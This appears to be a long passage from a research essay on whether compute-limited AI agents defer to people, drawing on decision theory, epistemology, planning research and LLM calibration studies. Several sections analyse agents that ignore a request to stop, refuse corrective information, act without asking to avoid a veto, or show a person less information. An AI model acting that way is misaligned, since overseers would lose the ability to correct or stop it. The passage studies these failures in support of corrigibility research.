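The assumption does little harm when information arrives without being requested. Javdani and colleagues used QMDP for their robot arm because the person is moving the joystick the whole time. An earlier version of the work, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), describes a system that "never tries to gather information" and justifies this partly on the grounds that people would probably find constant questions frustrating. The robot starts with movements that help with several goals, such as turning the fork and bringing it near the plate. In the user studies, people reached their goals faster and with less joystick input using the QMDP system than using the one that waited until it was confident. They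 preferred the QMDP system for eating but showed no significant preference between the two for simply grasping objects.

The user can correct this robot at any moment, because it keeps every goal in its belief and updates the probabilities with each movement of the joystick. It has no reason to ask the user about the goal, but unlike agents that keep one objective, it has a reason to pay attention to the user's input.

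Javdani and colleagues also describe a shortcut that would have destroyed this property. To save computation, many systems infer the goal from the arm's starting and current positions, ignoring the inputs in between. But the robot moves the arm too. If it infers that the person wants the carrot, it moves towards the carrot, then treats the new position as evidence that she wants the carrot. Its certainty keeps growing even if she does nothing. Javdani and colleagues avoided this by updating only on the person's inputs.

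Exact planning is intractable even for an assistant that only makes suggestions, according to a result by Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli that Javdani and colleagues cite. Choosing the best suggestions for a person to accept or reject is PSPACE-complete, although a simple greedy rule has a bounded loss.

### Compressing to a budget of bits

Information theory offers a way to decide what to discard instead of leaving it to chance. Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*, assume that an agent's beliefs are accurate but that it can't make full use of them when it acts. They measure this use by mutual information, the number of bits that an agent's action reveals about the hypothesis it was based on. The agent chooses its decision rule to maximise

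expected utility − λ × mutual information

where λ is the price of information. Their algorithm, BLASTS, draws a number of hypotheses from the posterior and starts with every action equally likely under each. It then repeatedly raises the probability of actions that do well under a given hypothesis, while favouring actions that are already common overall. Finally, it picks one of the hypotheses at random and takes an action from the rule for that hypothesis.

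Arumugam and colleagues tested this on a choice between three actions with expected rewards of −1, 0 and 1. When λ, the penalty on information, was low, the agent behaved like Thompson sampling. When λ was moderate, it stopped experimenting and always took the action with the best average. When λ was very high, it chose almost at random. A limit on information doesn't by itself force random choices, so the randomness seems to come from the algorithm. It starts from random choice and, when λ is high, moves away from it too slowly to get far in a fixed number of rounds.

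Surprisingly, when we apply the formula to our plan and include asking among the available actions, a shortage of capacity makes the agent more deferential. When each bit reduces the payoff by less than about 1, under the best rule the agent never asks, and carries out or drops the plan depending on the sampled objective. Between 1 and about 6.6 it sometimes asks, and above 6.6 it always asks. Asking is worth 9 under the harmless objective and −1 under the harmful one, which is nearly the best payoff under both, so the agent can choose it without distinguishing between them. This result depends on the designer making asking available, and on the agent averaging over an intact belief when it compares the actions.

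The earlier survey by Arumugam and colleagues applies the budget to the simplified substitute that an agent learns in place of its true problem. The loss from the simplification is the squared error in action values, averaged over the agent's belief. With a budget of zero bits, the best substitute for our plan is the mean, 4, and the average squared error is 324. If the plan instead had a 1% chance of losing 500, the error would be about 2,575. Squaring the error therefore helps preserve rare, very harmful objectives, which random samples tend to miss. Finding out which objective is right also takes few bits, on average 0.47 when the harmful one has a probability of 10% and 0.08 when it has a probability of 1%. These figures leave out the computation needed to find a good compression, which could be large.

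The survey also gives a limit on how much an agent with a budget of R bits can lose by learning the substitute. Over K episodes of H steps each, its expected total loss compared with the best policy is at most

√(ΓKR) + 2K(H + 1)√D(R)

where Γ is a constant and D(R) is the smallest average error achievable with R bits. The first term comes from learning, and its share per episode shrinks as K grows. The second grows in proportion to K, so the simplification may keep reducing the agent's payoff however long it runs.

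### When scarce computation preserves doubt

All the losses above start from an agent that has already computed its posterior, or can at least sample from it. Zhu, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating*, consider an agent for which the update itself takes effort. It wants its new belief q to be close to the correct posterior, but moving away from its old belief uses computation. So it minimises

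D(q ‖ posterior) + λD(q ‖ old belief)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and λ is the price of computation. The solution is

q ∝ old belief × likelihood^(1/(1 + λ))

When λ is zero, this is Bayes' rule. As λ rises, the exponent shrinks and the evidence counts for less, until the agent hardly changes its belief.

Suppose the agent starts out thinking our two objectives are equally likely, and evidence then favours the harmless one by nine to one. Full updating gives the harmful objective a probability of 10%. With λ at 1, the agent uses only the square root of the evidence, or three to one, and gives the harmful objective 25%. It then values acting now at −5 and asking at 6.5, so it asks. If it couldn't ask, it would drop the plan.

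Human data fit the formula fairly well. In a standard experiment, people see coloured chips drawn from one of two bags and estimate the probability that the bag is the mostly red one. Across eight papers, Zhu and colleagues found that people gave new evidence an average weight of 0.47 and their earlier beliefs 0.90, where Bayes' rule gives both a weight of 1. Their own reanalysis of 127 observations from four papers gave 0.33 and 0.95. Answers also move closer to Bayes' rule as children get older, which the model reproduces if computation gets easier with age. Other explanations are possible, such as people misjudging how informative a chip is.

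Vul's participants seem overconfident and Zhu's underconfident, although both theories attribute the behaviour to limited computation. The difference may arise because Vul's evidence comes mostly from choices and guesses, while participants in the chip experiments state a probability. Vul and colleagues note that people seem to use much more of the posterior when they judge how likely something is. A person or a machine could then hold a broad belief and still act on a single sample from it, so a system's stated confidence may not predict whether it will defer.

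Staying near the old belief preserves uncertainty only if the old belief was uncertain. If the agent had started by giving the harmful objective a 1% probability and the evidence should have raised that to 10%, the same λ would leave it at about 3%. A question that lowers the payoff by 2 is worth asking at 10% but not at 3%. The evidence the agent discounts could well be the person's own complaints. The model's conclusion also follows partly from its assumption that changing a belief takes computation and keeping one doesn't. An agent that has to spend memory on every objective it keeps would instead have an incentive to drop some of them.

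### The methods compared

The averages below are for our plan with a question that lowers the payoff by 1, using the true probabilities of 90% and 10%.

| Method | What it saves | What it discards | What the agent does | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | Nothing | Nothing | Asks | 8 |
| Mean objective | Memory, planning | The spread of payoffs | Acts | 4 |
| Most probable objective | Memory, planning, averaging | All alternatives and their stakes | Acts | 4 |
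| One sample | Planning | All objectives but one, at random | Acts 90% of the time, otherwise drops the plan | 3.6 |
| Ten samples | Planning | Objectives it happens to miss | Asks 65% of the time, otherwise acts | 6.6 |
| Thompson sampling | Planning | The spread, but only while choosing | Acts or drops the plan, then learns from any result | 3.6 at first, rising with experience |
| Ten particles | Memory, planning | Objectives it misses or loses in resampling | Same as ten samples, but a miss carries over | 6.6 at first |
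| QMDP | Planning | The need to seek information | Waits without asking, if waiting is free | 0 unless someone speaks up |
| Bit budget, above 6.6 per bit | Information used in choosing | Differences between objectives | Asks, if asking is an available action | 8 |
| Conservative updating, from even odds | Part of the update | Part of the evidence | Asks | 8 |

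## Checking whether discarded possibilities are reconsidered

An agent that ignores a possible objective to save computation may do little harm if it considers that objective again before any decision that depends on it. To do so, it must have stored the objective, and something must prompt it to look. Philosophers have studied the similar problem of when a limited reasoner may take a likely claim for granted, and computer scientists have studied when a robot with little time should stop and reconsider its plan.

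### Taking likely claims for granted

A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, such as 96%. Someone with an outright belief in the claim treats it as true and ignores the chance that it is false. In *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, Ross and Schroeder (2011) argue that people need outright beliefs because reasoning with credences alone would take too much work.

In one of their examples, Renzo has twenty minutes to return a DVD. One train costs $3 and will get him there on time. Another costs $2 but has a 50% chance of missing his stop, in which case he would pay a $5 fine. The average costs are $3 and $4.50, so he takes the first train. If he also considers a one in 10,000 chance that the scanner will reject his ticket and he will have to buy another, he has twice as many cases to work through, but the averages rise by at most 0.03 cents.

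Staffel (2019), in *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?*, gives an example in which the simplification has a larger effect. Someone wants to know how likely it is to rain during a tennis match but can't remember where the match will take place. She gives New York and Boston a probability of 48% each and Los Angeles 4%. The chance of rain is 70% in New York, 90% in Boston and 10% in Los Angeles, so the chance of rain at the match is

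0.48 × 0.7 + 0.48 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.772

If she assumes the match isn't in Los Angeles, the other two cities become equally likely, and she can average 0.7 and 0.9 to get 0.8. Her error is 0.028, which is 0.04, the probability she ignored, times 0.7, the difference between the chance of rain in Los Angeles and the average for the other two cities.

The same 4% can matter far more when an agent is choosing what to do. Suppose a plan is worth +10 to a person under objectives with a total probability of 96%, and −300 under one with a probability of 4%. On average it is worth 9.6 − 12 = −2.4, so the agent shouldn't carry it out unasked. If the agent drops the 4%, it values the plan at 10, an error of 0.04 × 310 = 12.4.

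Like the confidence thresholds in the last section, a rule that discards any possibility less likely than 5% doesn't account for the stakes. It works well for estimating the chance of rain only because that chance can't go below 0 or above 1. If asking the person lowers the payoff by 1, asking about the plan is worth 8.6, but an agent that has discarded the 4% possibility acts without asking.

### Whether high stakes bring a possibility back

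Ross and Schroeder think people avoid this mistake because they don't always act on their outright beliefs. On their account, believing a claim involves an automatic tendency to treat it as true, which the believer overrides when the harm from being wrong is obvious.

For example, Hannah tells Sarah that the sandwich on the right of the fridge is almond butter and the one on the left is peanut butter. When a friend with no allergies asks for almond butter, Sarah offers her the sandwich on the right. Sarah's nephew could die from eating peanuts, so she gives him the tuna sandwich in the middle, although he would slightly prefer almond butter. Sarah has the same evidence about the sandwiches in both cases.

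According to Ross and Schroeder, the tendency to simplify has to be automatic. If people always reasoned first about whether to simplify, they would face the same infinite regress as when reasoning about how much to think. They could avoid the regress only by starting with every possibility, which was too hard in the first place.

Sarah may have stopped considering that Hannah could have mixed up the sandwiches, but she still knows what peanuts would do to her allergic nephew, which prompts her to consider the possibility again. An agent that drops a possible objective may have no such reminder. In the +10/−300 plan, the loss of 300 exists only under the 4% objective, so an agent that has dropped that objective no longer knows that the stakes are high.

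### Setting possibilities aside without deleting them

Staffel describes a method that Harsanyi proposed in *Acceptance of empirical statements* (1985), in which the reasoner keeps a full set of credences in the background. In each situation she rules out some possibilities and rescales her credences in the rest, as if she had learned that the excluded ones were false. In the next situation she can start again from the full set.

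Palmira's *Reasoning simplifying attitudes* likewise points out that a person only has to leave a possibility out of their current reasoning. A lawyer can treat her client as innocent while preparing the defence and still believe the client is guilty. An agent that set aside unlikely objectives in this way would save computation on each decision, but not memory.

Staffel argues that Harsanyi's method may also fail to save computation. The rescaling uses the same formula as updating on evidence, which is intractable in general, as an earlier section explained. If outright beliefs exist to make reasoning easier, managing them with a method as hard as full Bayesian reasoning defeats their purpose. Staffel concludes that people don't use Harsanyi's method and that this isn't irrational.

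People may use simpler rules instead, such as rounding any credence above 90% up to certainty and leaving the others alone. Their credences then no longer add up to 1. If the tennis fan ignores Los Angeles without rescaling, she gets 0.768 for rain and 0.192 for no rain, a total of only 0.96. Staffel thinks small inconsistencies like this usually do little harm, and here 0.768 is closer than the rescaled 0.8 to the 0.772 she would get by including Los Angeles. But the same shortcut gives the +10/−300 plan a value of 9.6, which is almost as wrong as the 10 she would get with rescaling. For an agent deciding whether to ask, inconsistency matters much less than leaving out the loss. Staffel also makes an exception for high stakes. For example, someone buying travel insurance shouldn't take it for granted that she won't have an accident.

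Kinney (2025), in *How (Relational) Beliefs Simplify Reasoning*, offers a computationally tractable version of the rescaling. In his model, the outright beliefs are about which claims influence which others. An agent that takes it for granted that two questions are unrelated doesn't have to revise its answer to one when it learns about the other. This might let an agent keep unlikely objectives without much computation. It could also fail in a new way, because an agent that takes it for granted that a person's complaints are unrelated to what it should maximise won't revise its view of what to maximise when the person complains.

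Tang (2015), in *Belief and cognitive limitations*, argues that Ross and Schroeder's account of outright belief doesn't solve the problem of limited reasoning it was meant to solve. If he is right, compute-bounded agents have less to gain from treating a likely objective as certain, and one argument for expecting collapse is weaker. Alexander Dinges argues that high credences can simplify reasoning just as outright beliefs do, though Palmira disagrees. On Dinges's view, a system could treat its objective as settled while its recorded probability was only 96%, so reading that probability wouldn't reveal this.

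Musolff and Zimmermann (2025) found something similar in people. In *Model Uncertainty*, they asked participants to estimate a company's value when either of two models might be the right one. When the models were complex, participants completely ignored this uncertainty in their actions, although their stated beliefs still reflected it. They were also more confident that their actions were best.

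This seems to conflict with the evidence Staffel cites that people pay more attention to small chances of error when more is at stake. For example, people who are fairly confident that a bank opens on Saturdays tend to take it for granted unless getting there is extremely important. The difference may be that the bank question is simple and the stakes are obvious. If so, people reconsider least reliably in complicated problems, where they have the most reason to simplify.

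### Committing to plans

Research on planning starts from the idea that an agent can also save computation by no longer comparing all its options once it has decided what to do. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, proposed a design for artificial agents based on this idea. For example, an agent that plans to attend a one o'clock meeting needs to work out how to get there, but it can ignore anything that would make it miss the meeting.

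In this design, a filter removes options that conflict with the agent's current plans. A second mechanism, the filter override, checks for signs that a conflicting option deserves attention anyway. If it finds one, the agent deliberates by comparing the option properly with its plan, though it may still keep the plan.

Bratman and colleagues illustrate the override with a repair robot, Rosie, that brings a new picture tube to fix a blank screen. If Rosie finds the contrast turned down, she should reconsider, because turning it up is much cheaper than replacing the tube. If she finds that she could repair the old tube, the time spent comparing repair with replacement might outweigh the benefit of a slightly better choice. She would then do better to replace the tube and go on to her next job.

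No override can get every case right. If an override could always detect when deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change of plan, it could make the change itself, and the agent would have no need to deliberate. The designer has to choose between more wasted deliberation and more missed opportunities.

Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might eventually adjust the override, making it less sensitive after too much fruitless deliberation and more sensitive after too many missed opportunities. This could be risky for an agent that is unsure of its objective. The agent can easily notice wasted time, but if it has dropped the objective under which its actions do harm, it won't count that harm as a mistake. It would then keep making the override less sensitive.

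### The Tileworld experiments

David Kinny and Michael Georgeff compared agents with different levels of commitment to their plans in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991). They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and disappear and an agent scores points by reaching them before they disappear. They varied how quickly the grid changed and how long the agent took to make a plan, and ran five games for each data point. One agent made a new plan after every step, another after every four steps, and a third only when it had finished its current plan.

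When planning was slow, the agent that finished its plans did best. When planning was quick, the agents that replanned more often caught up with it in fast-changing grids, where a plan soon goes out of date. Kinny and Georgeff also tested a committed agent that replanned if the hole it was heading for disappeared, and this agent beat the more cautious ones at every rate of change tested.

Five games is a small sample, but Pollack found a similar advantage for commitment in a much larger experiment, reported in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*. She compared 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination. Her version of Tileworld was also more complicated. For example, the agent had to refuel, and it scored more if it filled a hole with tiles of the right shape.

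The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every rate of change, and its lead was largest at intermediate rates. The difference wasn't statistically significant in the slowest and fastest worlds. In slow worlds an agent has time to consider most options, so committing saves it little. In the fastest world both agents failed at nearly everything.

These results support the view that agents with little computation do better to commit, at least to plans. They also suggest that a committed agent can still reconsider, since Kinny and Georgeff's most successful agent did so rarely but at the right moment. The disappearance of the target hole is a good trigger because the agent can detect it without planning and it makes the rest of the plan useless. An agent with little computation could presumably check one or two triggers like this for its objectives too,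 if such triggers existed.

Finding such triggers is harder for objectives. Kinny and Georgeff's agent observed its world perfectly and without using any resources, so it always knew when its target had gone. It was supposed to maximise points, which it could count, so only its plans were open to doubt. Suppose that filling some of the holes harmed the person who owned the grid. The agent's score would rise as it did more damage, and because nothing on the grid would show the harm, the agent could find out about it only from the owner.

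The experiments also measured success by total score, so an agent could make up for a missed hole by filling others. An agent that carries out the +10/−300 plan in the wrong case needs thirty successes to make up for it. If the harm is irreversible, the person may not accept later successes as compensation.

### What should reopen the question

Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, asks what should trigger a filter override. He rejects replanning at fixed intervals because the passage of time matters less than what has changed. Comparing the overall value of a new option with that of the current plan would take relevant changes into account, but would require almost as much computation as deliberating.

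Cariani's proposal is to compare options on separate factors, such as a hole's points or its distance, and to use only factors that the agent can assess with little or no computation. The agent should reconsider if, for at least one such factor *i*,

dᵢ(alternative) − dᵢ(current plan) > τᵢ

Here dᵢ is the option's score on that factor, and τᵢ is a threshold that can differ between factors. When a 7-point hole appears, an agent heading for a 5-point hole reconsiders if its threshold for points is 1 but not if the threshold is 3. Factors that the agent would have to work out never trigger reconsideration. Cariani defends this by arguing that agents shouldn't do complex calculations just to decide whether to deliberate.

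He doesn't discuss requests to stop, and an agent following his rule wouldn't necessarily respond to one. Stopping earns no points, so it can't beat the current plan on that factor. In his formal version, an option also has to answer the same question as something already in the plan. If the agent's question is which hole to fill and its list of answers contains only holes, it can't compare "none of them" with its current plan.

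A designer could fix both problems by making stopping a possible answer to every question and adding a factor for whether an option complies with the person's latest request. If complying scores 1, not complying scores 0 and the threshold is 0.5, every request to stop makes the agent reconsider. This would take little computation, because the agent only has to recognise the request. If a full review of its objectives takes one unit of computation, reviewing them before each of a hundred decisions would take 100 units, while reviewing them only when the person objects, say twice, would take 2.

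Reconsidering doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop. Suppose two agents have started the +10/−300 plan after ignoring the 4% objective, but one has set it aside and the other has deleted it. The person tells them to stop, which she would do 90% of the time if the plan harmed her and 5% of the time if it didn't. The first agent restores the 4% and updates on her request, which raises the probability of harm to about 43%. The plan is now worth about −123, so the agent stops. The second agent also reconsiders, but it treats her request as a mistake and continues, like Carey's robot that gave the harmful case zero probability.

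A trigger that depends on the person also works only if she notices the problem in time. An agent that defers shows her the plan before acting, but one that waits for an objection may already have done something irreversible. It therefore needs its own triggers, and these can't depend on the objectives it has kept. It could check whether it can undo the action and how much of the person's money the action spends. It can often check these with little computation and without knowing what the person wants. If either check prompts it to restore the 4% before acting, it will value acting at −2.4 and asking at 8.6, so it will ask.

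## Checking whether an approximate reasoner still values learning

An agent that still considers several objectives possible will ask which is right only if it expects the answer to improve its choice. Good's theorem shows that, for an ideal reasoner, an answer that takes no resources to get can't make the choice worse on average. But the theorem assumes that the agent trusts its own reasoning, and a compute-bounded agent may have good reason not to.

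### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent has to choose an action a and can first observe one of several possible results e, at no cost. Let P(e) be the probability it gives to each result, and U(a | e) the expected payoff of the action if that result occurs. An agent that chooses now has to settle on one action for all the results, so the most it can expect is

maxₐ Σ P(e)U(a | e)

An agent that looks first can choose a different action after each result, so it expects

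Σ P(e) maxₐ U(a | e)

The expected value of looking first can't be smaller than the value of acting without looking. After any result, the agent can still take the action that looked best beforehand, and it will switch only to something at least as good given what it has seen. So every term in the sum is at least as large as it would have been without looking. The two values are equal only if one action is best after every result.

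As before, the plan is worth +10 to a person with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1, so acting now has an expected value of 4 and learning the objective first has an expected value of 9.

I. J. Good published the theorem in 1967, but Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of it in an unpublished note in the 1920s. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to another forerunner, a paper Hosiasson published in 1931.

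Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, spells out what the proof takes for granted:

- The agent maximises expected payoff and is certain that it will still do so after learning.
- It is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule.
- Learning is free and leaves the same actions available, with the same payoffs.
- Looking doesn't change the thing the agent is looking at.

Skyrms illustrates the last of these with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When Abbott asks if he is sure it's dry, Costello says yes, because he lit it earlier to check. Asking people questions can have a similar effect. Neth points out that Rob's proposal might change what Alice wants, and that Rob might even have an incentive to make her preferences easier to satisfy.

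Some designers may also want agents that don't maximise expected payoff, such as agents that give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Neth notes that these agents sometimes avoid free evidence because it might mislead them.

### Doubting one's own updating

Neth mainly challenges the assumption that the agent is certain it will update correctly. Exact updating is intractable, as an earlier section explained, and with continuous variables it isn't computable in general. An agent that knows it can only approximate should therefore assign some probability to getting an update wrong. This holds even with unlimited computing power, because the agent is a physical system and could malfunction.

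Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Ann can decline to bet on the second of two flips, take an even bet of 1 on either side, or take a very risky bet that wins 2 or loses 10. If she doesn't see the first flip, her best expected payoff is 0. If she sees it and updates correctly, she thinks the same side will come up again with probability 2/3, so the even bet on that side is worth 1/3 on average and the very risky one is worth −2.

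But Ann suspects that she might overreact to the first flip by becoming more than 90% sure that the same side would come up again, in which case she would take the very risky bet. (Neth sets her confidence at exactly 90%, where the two bets tie.) If she assigns probability ε to overreacting, looking at the first flip is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε. This is negative when ε is more than 1/7, so she should then refuse to look, even though looking is free. This holds even if she would in fact have updated perfectly, because the calculation uses the probability she assigns to overreacting, not what she would actually do.

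Neth proves that for any such doubt, however small, there is some choice in which the agent should refuse free information. Suppose a piece of evidence ought to leave an agent 80% sure that an objective is harmless, but the agent might end up 90% sure instead. The +10/−50 plan is worth carrying out only above about 83%, so the agent would carry it out at 90% when it should not. Suppose also that the plan has an effect only when this evidence turns up. If the agent doesn't look, it drops the plan and gets 0. If it looks, it gains nothing when it updates correctly and loses 2 on average when it doesn't. One can choose payoffs that put the break-even point between any faulty belief and the correct one.

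The proof assumes that the agent's errors are unrelated to which action is actually best. This excludes a clairvoyant, who breaks Bayes' rule by knowing more than the evidence implies. Under the same assumption, doubts about updating cannot make learning more valuable.

Good's theorem can still hold for an agent that approximates. Skyrms shows that it requires neither exact updating nor a description of the evidence, as long as the agent trusts the belief it will end up with. An agent has this trust if finding out now that it would later be 70% sure of something would make it 70% sure at once. The result also covers an agent that receives no new evidence and only thinks. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) relies on a similar condition for an agent that refines its own values by noticing distinctions it had missed.

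A rough check that is right 80% of the time can meet this condition, provided the agent gives the result no more weight than that accuracy warrants. An agent that draws ten objectives from its own posterior and then treats them as the only possibilities doesn't meet it. If all ten draws are harmless, the agent becomes certain that the +10/−50 plan is safe. Before drawing, it would have put the chance of harm after ten harmless draws at still 10%.

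### How much doubt it takes

Neth's theorem shows that some choice exists in which the agent should refuse to learn, but not that an assistant is likely to face one. For the +10/−50 plan, we can work out how much doubt would be needed. Suppose the agent can learn the true objective for free, but with probability f it processes the answer so badly that it chooses the wrong way, carrying out the plan when it is harmful and dropping it when it is good. With a 10% chance of the harmful objective, learning is worth

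9(1 − f) − 5f = 9 − 14f

Acting without learning is worth 4, so the agent should refuse to learn only if f is more than 5/14, or about 36%. This limit falls quickly as the agent becomes more confident that the plan is good.

| Chance of the harmful objective | Value of acting now | Most that learning can add | Failure rate above which the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 5 | 36% |
| 1% | 9.4 | 0.5 | 4.8% |
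| 0.1% | 9.94 | 0.05 | 0.5% |

The agent tolerates the most doubt, a failure rate of 50%, when the chance of harm is one in six, the point at which it is indifferent between carrying out the plan and dropping it. Above that point it would drop the plan if left alone, and the failure rate it tolerates falls again, to 17% when the chance of harm is one half and to about 2% when it is 90%. Doubts about updating therefore matter mainly when the agent is already nearly certain about whether the plan is harmful.

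A failure rate of 36% seems far too high for a competent machine that has asked a plain question, because understanding "no, don't book it" takes very little inference. A rate of 0.5% is more plausible, especially if the answer is long, ambiguous, or only indirectly relevant to the plan.

An agent at 0.1% estimates that it loses at most 0.05 by refusing. But if it reached 0.1% by discarding objectives to save memory, and the correct figure is 10%, it loses up to 5. Self-doubt and collapse make each other worse here, because an agent with a narrower belief needs less self-doubt to refuse the answer that could correct that belief. Neth also warns that even one failure to defer could be catastrophic if the agent can change the world irreversibly.

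The kind of error matters as well as the rate. The calculation above assumes that faulty updating makes the agent choose the wrong way. Suppose instead that the agent underreacts, like the conservative updaters described earlier, and moves only part of the way from its old belief to the correct one. With two possible objectives, and payoffs that depend only on which one is true, free information then can't hurt it on average. It changes its action only once its belief has passed the point where the change pays, and the correct belief lies further in the same direction. (Neth's general proof still applies to such an agent, but only through choices whose payoffs depend on the evidence itself.)

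An agent has a reason to refuse information about an ordinary plan like this one only if it fears that it will overreact to the answer or misread it. Most of Neth's everyday cases involve this fear. For example, a teacher may grade papers without seeing the names because an A on a student's first paper might influence her too much when she grades the second. Limited computation can make an agent underreact, as conservative updaters do, or overreact by becoming certain after only a few samples.

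### Asking for information and accepting a veto

As the second hotel case showed, a machine that asks for information and then decides for itself may ignore the answer, but a veto takes effect regardless of the machine's judgment. Neth observes that this difference doesn't matter in the original off-switch game, where the person never gives a wrong answer and the machine always updates correctly.

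Neth's argument about faulty updating applies to asking for information. Under a veto, it doesn't matter how well the machine processes the answer, because it has no decision left to make. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability ε, a veto on the +10/−50 plan is worth 9 − 14ε. A machine that asks and then decides for itself chooses wrongly whenever exactly one of the two, the person or the machine, makes a mistake. If the person errs 5% of the time and the machine mishandles 10% of answers, the machine chooses wrongly 14% of the time, so asking for information is worth about 7.0 and accepting a veto 8.3.

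A machine that doubts its own updating therefore has an extra reason to let someone else decide, so on this point limited computation favours deference. Neth compares Ann to Odysseus, who knew that hearing the Sirens would ruin his judgement. Ann refuses to listen, but a veto is closer to what Odysseus did, which was to have himself tied to the mast so that he could listen safely.

This advantage depends on the veto working without the machine's help. If the machine has to interpret a refusal before it stops, the veto again depends on the machine's updating. The machine might misread the refusal, or conclude that the person was mistaken and carry on. A veto also doesn't protect against the person's own errors, which an earlier section covered. A machine that puts the chance of harm at 0.1% should accept a veto only from someone who is wrong less than 0.5% of the time, the same limit that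 applies to errors in its own updating.

### When the machine has private information

A veto works less well when the machine has seen something the person hasn't. Therefore, in Garber and colleagues' file-deletion game, described earlier, the machine does best to run some code without asking, even though the person is perfectly rational.

They also prove a counterpart of Good's theorem for two players. If the person and the machine follow the best joint plan, giving either of them more information never lowers their average payoff. The extra information can still make the machine defer less, as another version of the file-deletion game shows. The computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the machine has written code of type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely. Only the machine knows the type of code. Not running the code is worth 0.

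| Version | Running code A | Running code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the person can see only the first digit of the version number. If it is a 2, she should approve. If it is a 1, the code is worth −0.75 on average, so she should refuse. Given these answers, the machine does best to ask every time, which gives an average payoff of 1.

Now suppose she can see the whole version number. She can refuse on 1.0, where code B does the most damage, and approve on 1.1 and 2.0. This is ideal for code B, but for code A it blocks a gain of 1 on version 1.0 and allows a loss of 2 on version 1.1. The machine does better to run code A without asking, because it then gets the gain as well as the loss. The average payoff rises to 4/3, and because the machine now asks only about code B, she can infer from the question that the code is type B.

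Letting the machine describe what it has seen fixes this if it can describe everything, because the person then knows all that the machine knows. A limited channel can have the opposite effect. In an example from Garber and colleagues, the machine may be in any of three situations, two of them dangerous and one in which acting alone is fairly safe. If it can't send messages, it always defers, for an average payoff of 7.5. If it can send one of two messages, it can tell the person which dangerous situation it is in and act alone in the third, which raises the average to 9.75. With three messages, it can defer every time again. (In the paper's figures, always deferring with two messages also gives 9.75, but raising one of the payoffs by half breaks the tie in favour of acting alone.) The dangerous situations can be made as rare as one likes, so a single extra message can take the machine from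 always deferring to almost never deferring.

These policies maximise the payoff that the two players share. But Garber and colleagues argue that the payoff in a model may leave out some of what the person cares about, in which case avoiding shutdown to maximise it is a concern.

Garber and colleagues also consider a person who decides only from what she sees herself and infers nothing from being asked. Giving her more information can again make the machine defer less, and here it can also lower the payoff. In one example, the average payoff is 1/2 when her view of the situation is coarse and 1/3 when it is detailed. Much like Ann, she can be hurt by free information because she doesn't draw all the right conclusions. A machine that could choose what to show her might therefore have a reason to show her less.

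Finding the best joint plan is hard. Garber and colleagues prove that deciding whether any plan reaches a given average payoff is NP-complete, although it becomes easy if the person ignores the machine's signals. A compute-bounded machine may therefore choose a worse plan. Garber and colleagues caution that their results may not describe how such a machine would behave.

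## Measuring whether trained models know how sure to be

As an earlier section showed, an agent that is 99% sure that the +10/−50 plan is harmless, when it should be only 90% sure, will act without asking. Nobody can yet read a distribution over objectives out of a large language model, but researchers can measure a model's calibration, which is how closely its confidence in its answers matches how often they are right.

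### Bins, scores and sources of confidence

The most common measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into bins by confidence. For each bin, one takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that are right, then averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 90% confident in 60 of its answers, and 45 of those (75%) are right. It is 60% confident in the other 40, and 24 of those (60%) are right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

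A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence isn't useful. This model got 69 answers right, so it could have had an ECE of zero by stating 69% every time, but that wouldn't have helped anyone decide which answers to check. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means the confidence carries no information about which answers are right.

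The Brier score captures both properties. It is the average of (q − a)², where q is the stated confidence and a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer is right with probability p, the expected score is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is lowest when q equals p. A rule with this property is a proper scoring rule, because the best strategy under it is to state one's true confidence. A model that is right 70% of the time averages 0.21 if it says 70% and 0.30 if it says 100%.

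Researchers can get q by asking the model to state it or by reading the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of its answer. Companies often don't reveal token probabilities, and these can mislead when a model reasons before it answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found that a model that reasons first had usually settled on an answer during its reasoning, so it wrote that answer with a probability near 1 whether or not it was right. These probabilities had an ECE of 0.36, but small differences between them still separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.72.

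### How post-training changes confidence

Early results were encouraging. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues had models judge whether their own answers were true, and measured confidence by the probability of the word "true". *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reports that the models did this poorly at first but much better after seeing up to 20 examples.

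OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report plotted the model's confidence against its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The two matched closely after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, but no longer did after reinforcement learning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the plot. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the pretrained model's expected calibration error (ECE) as 0.7, which must mean 0.7%.

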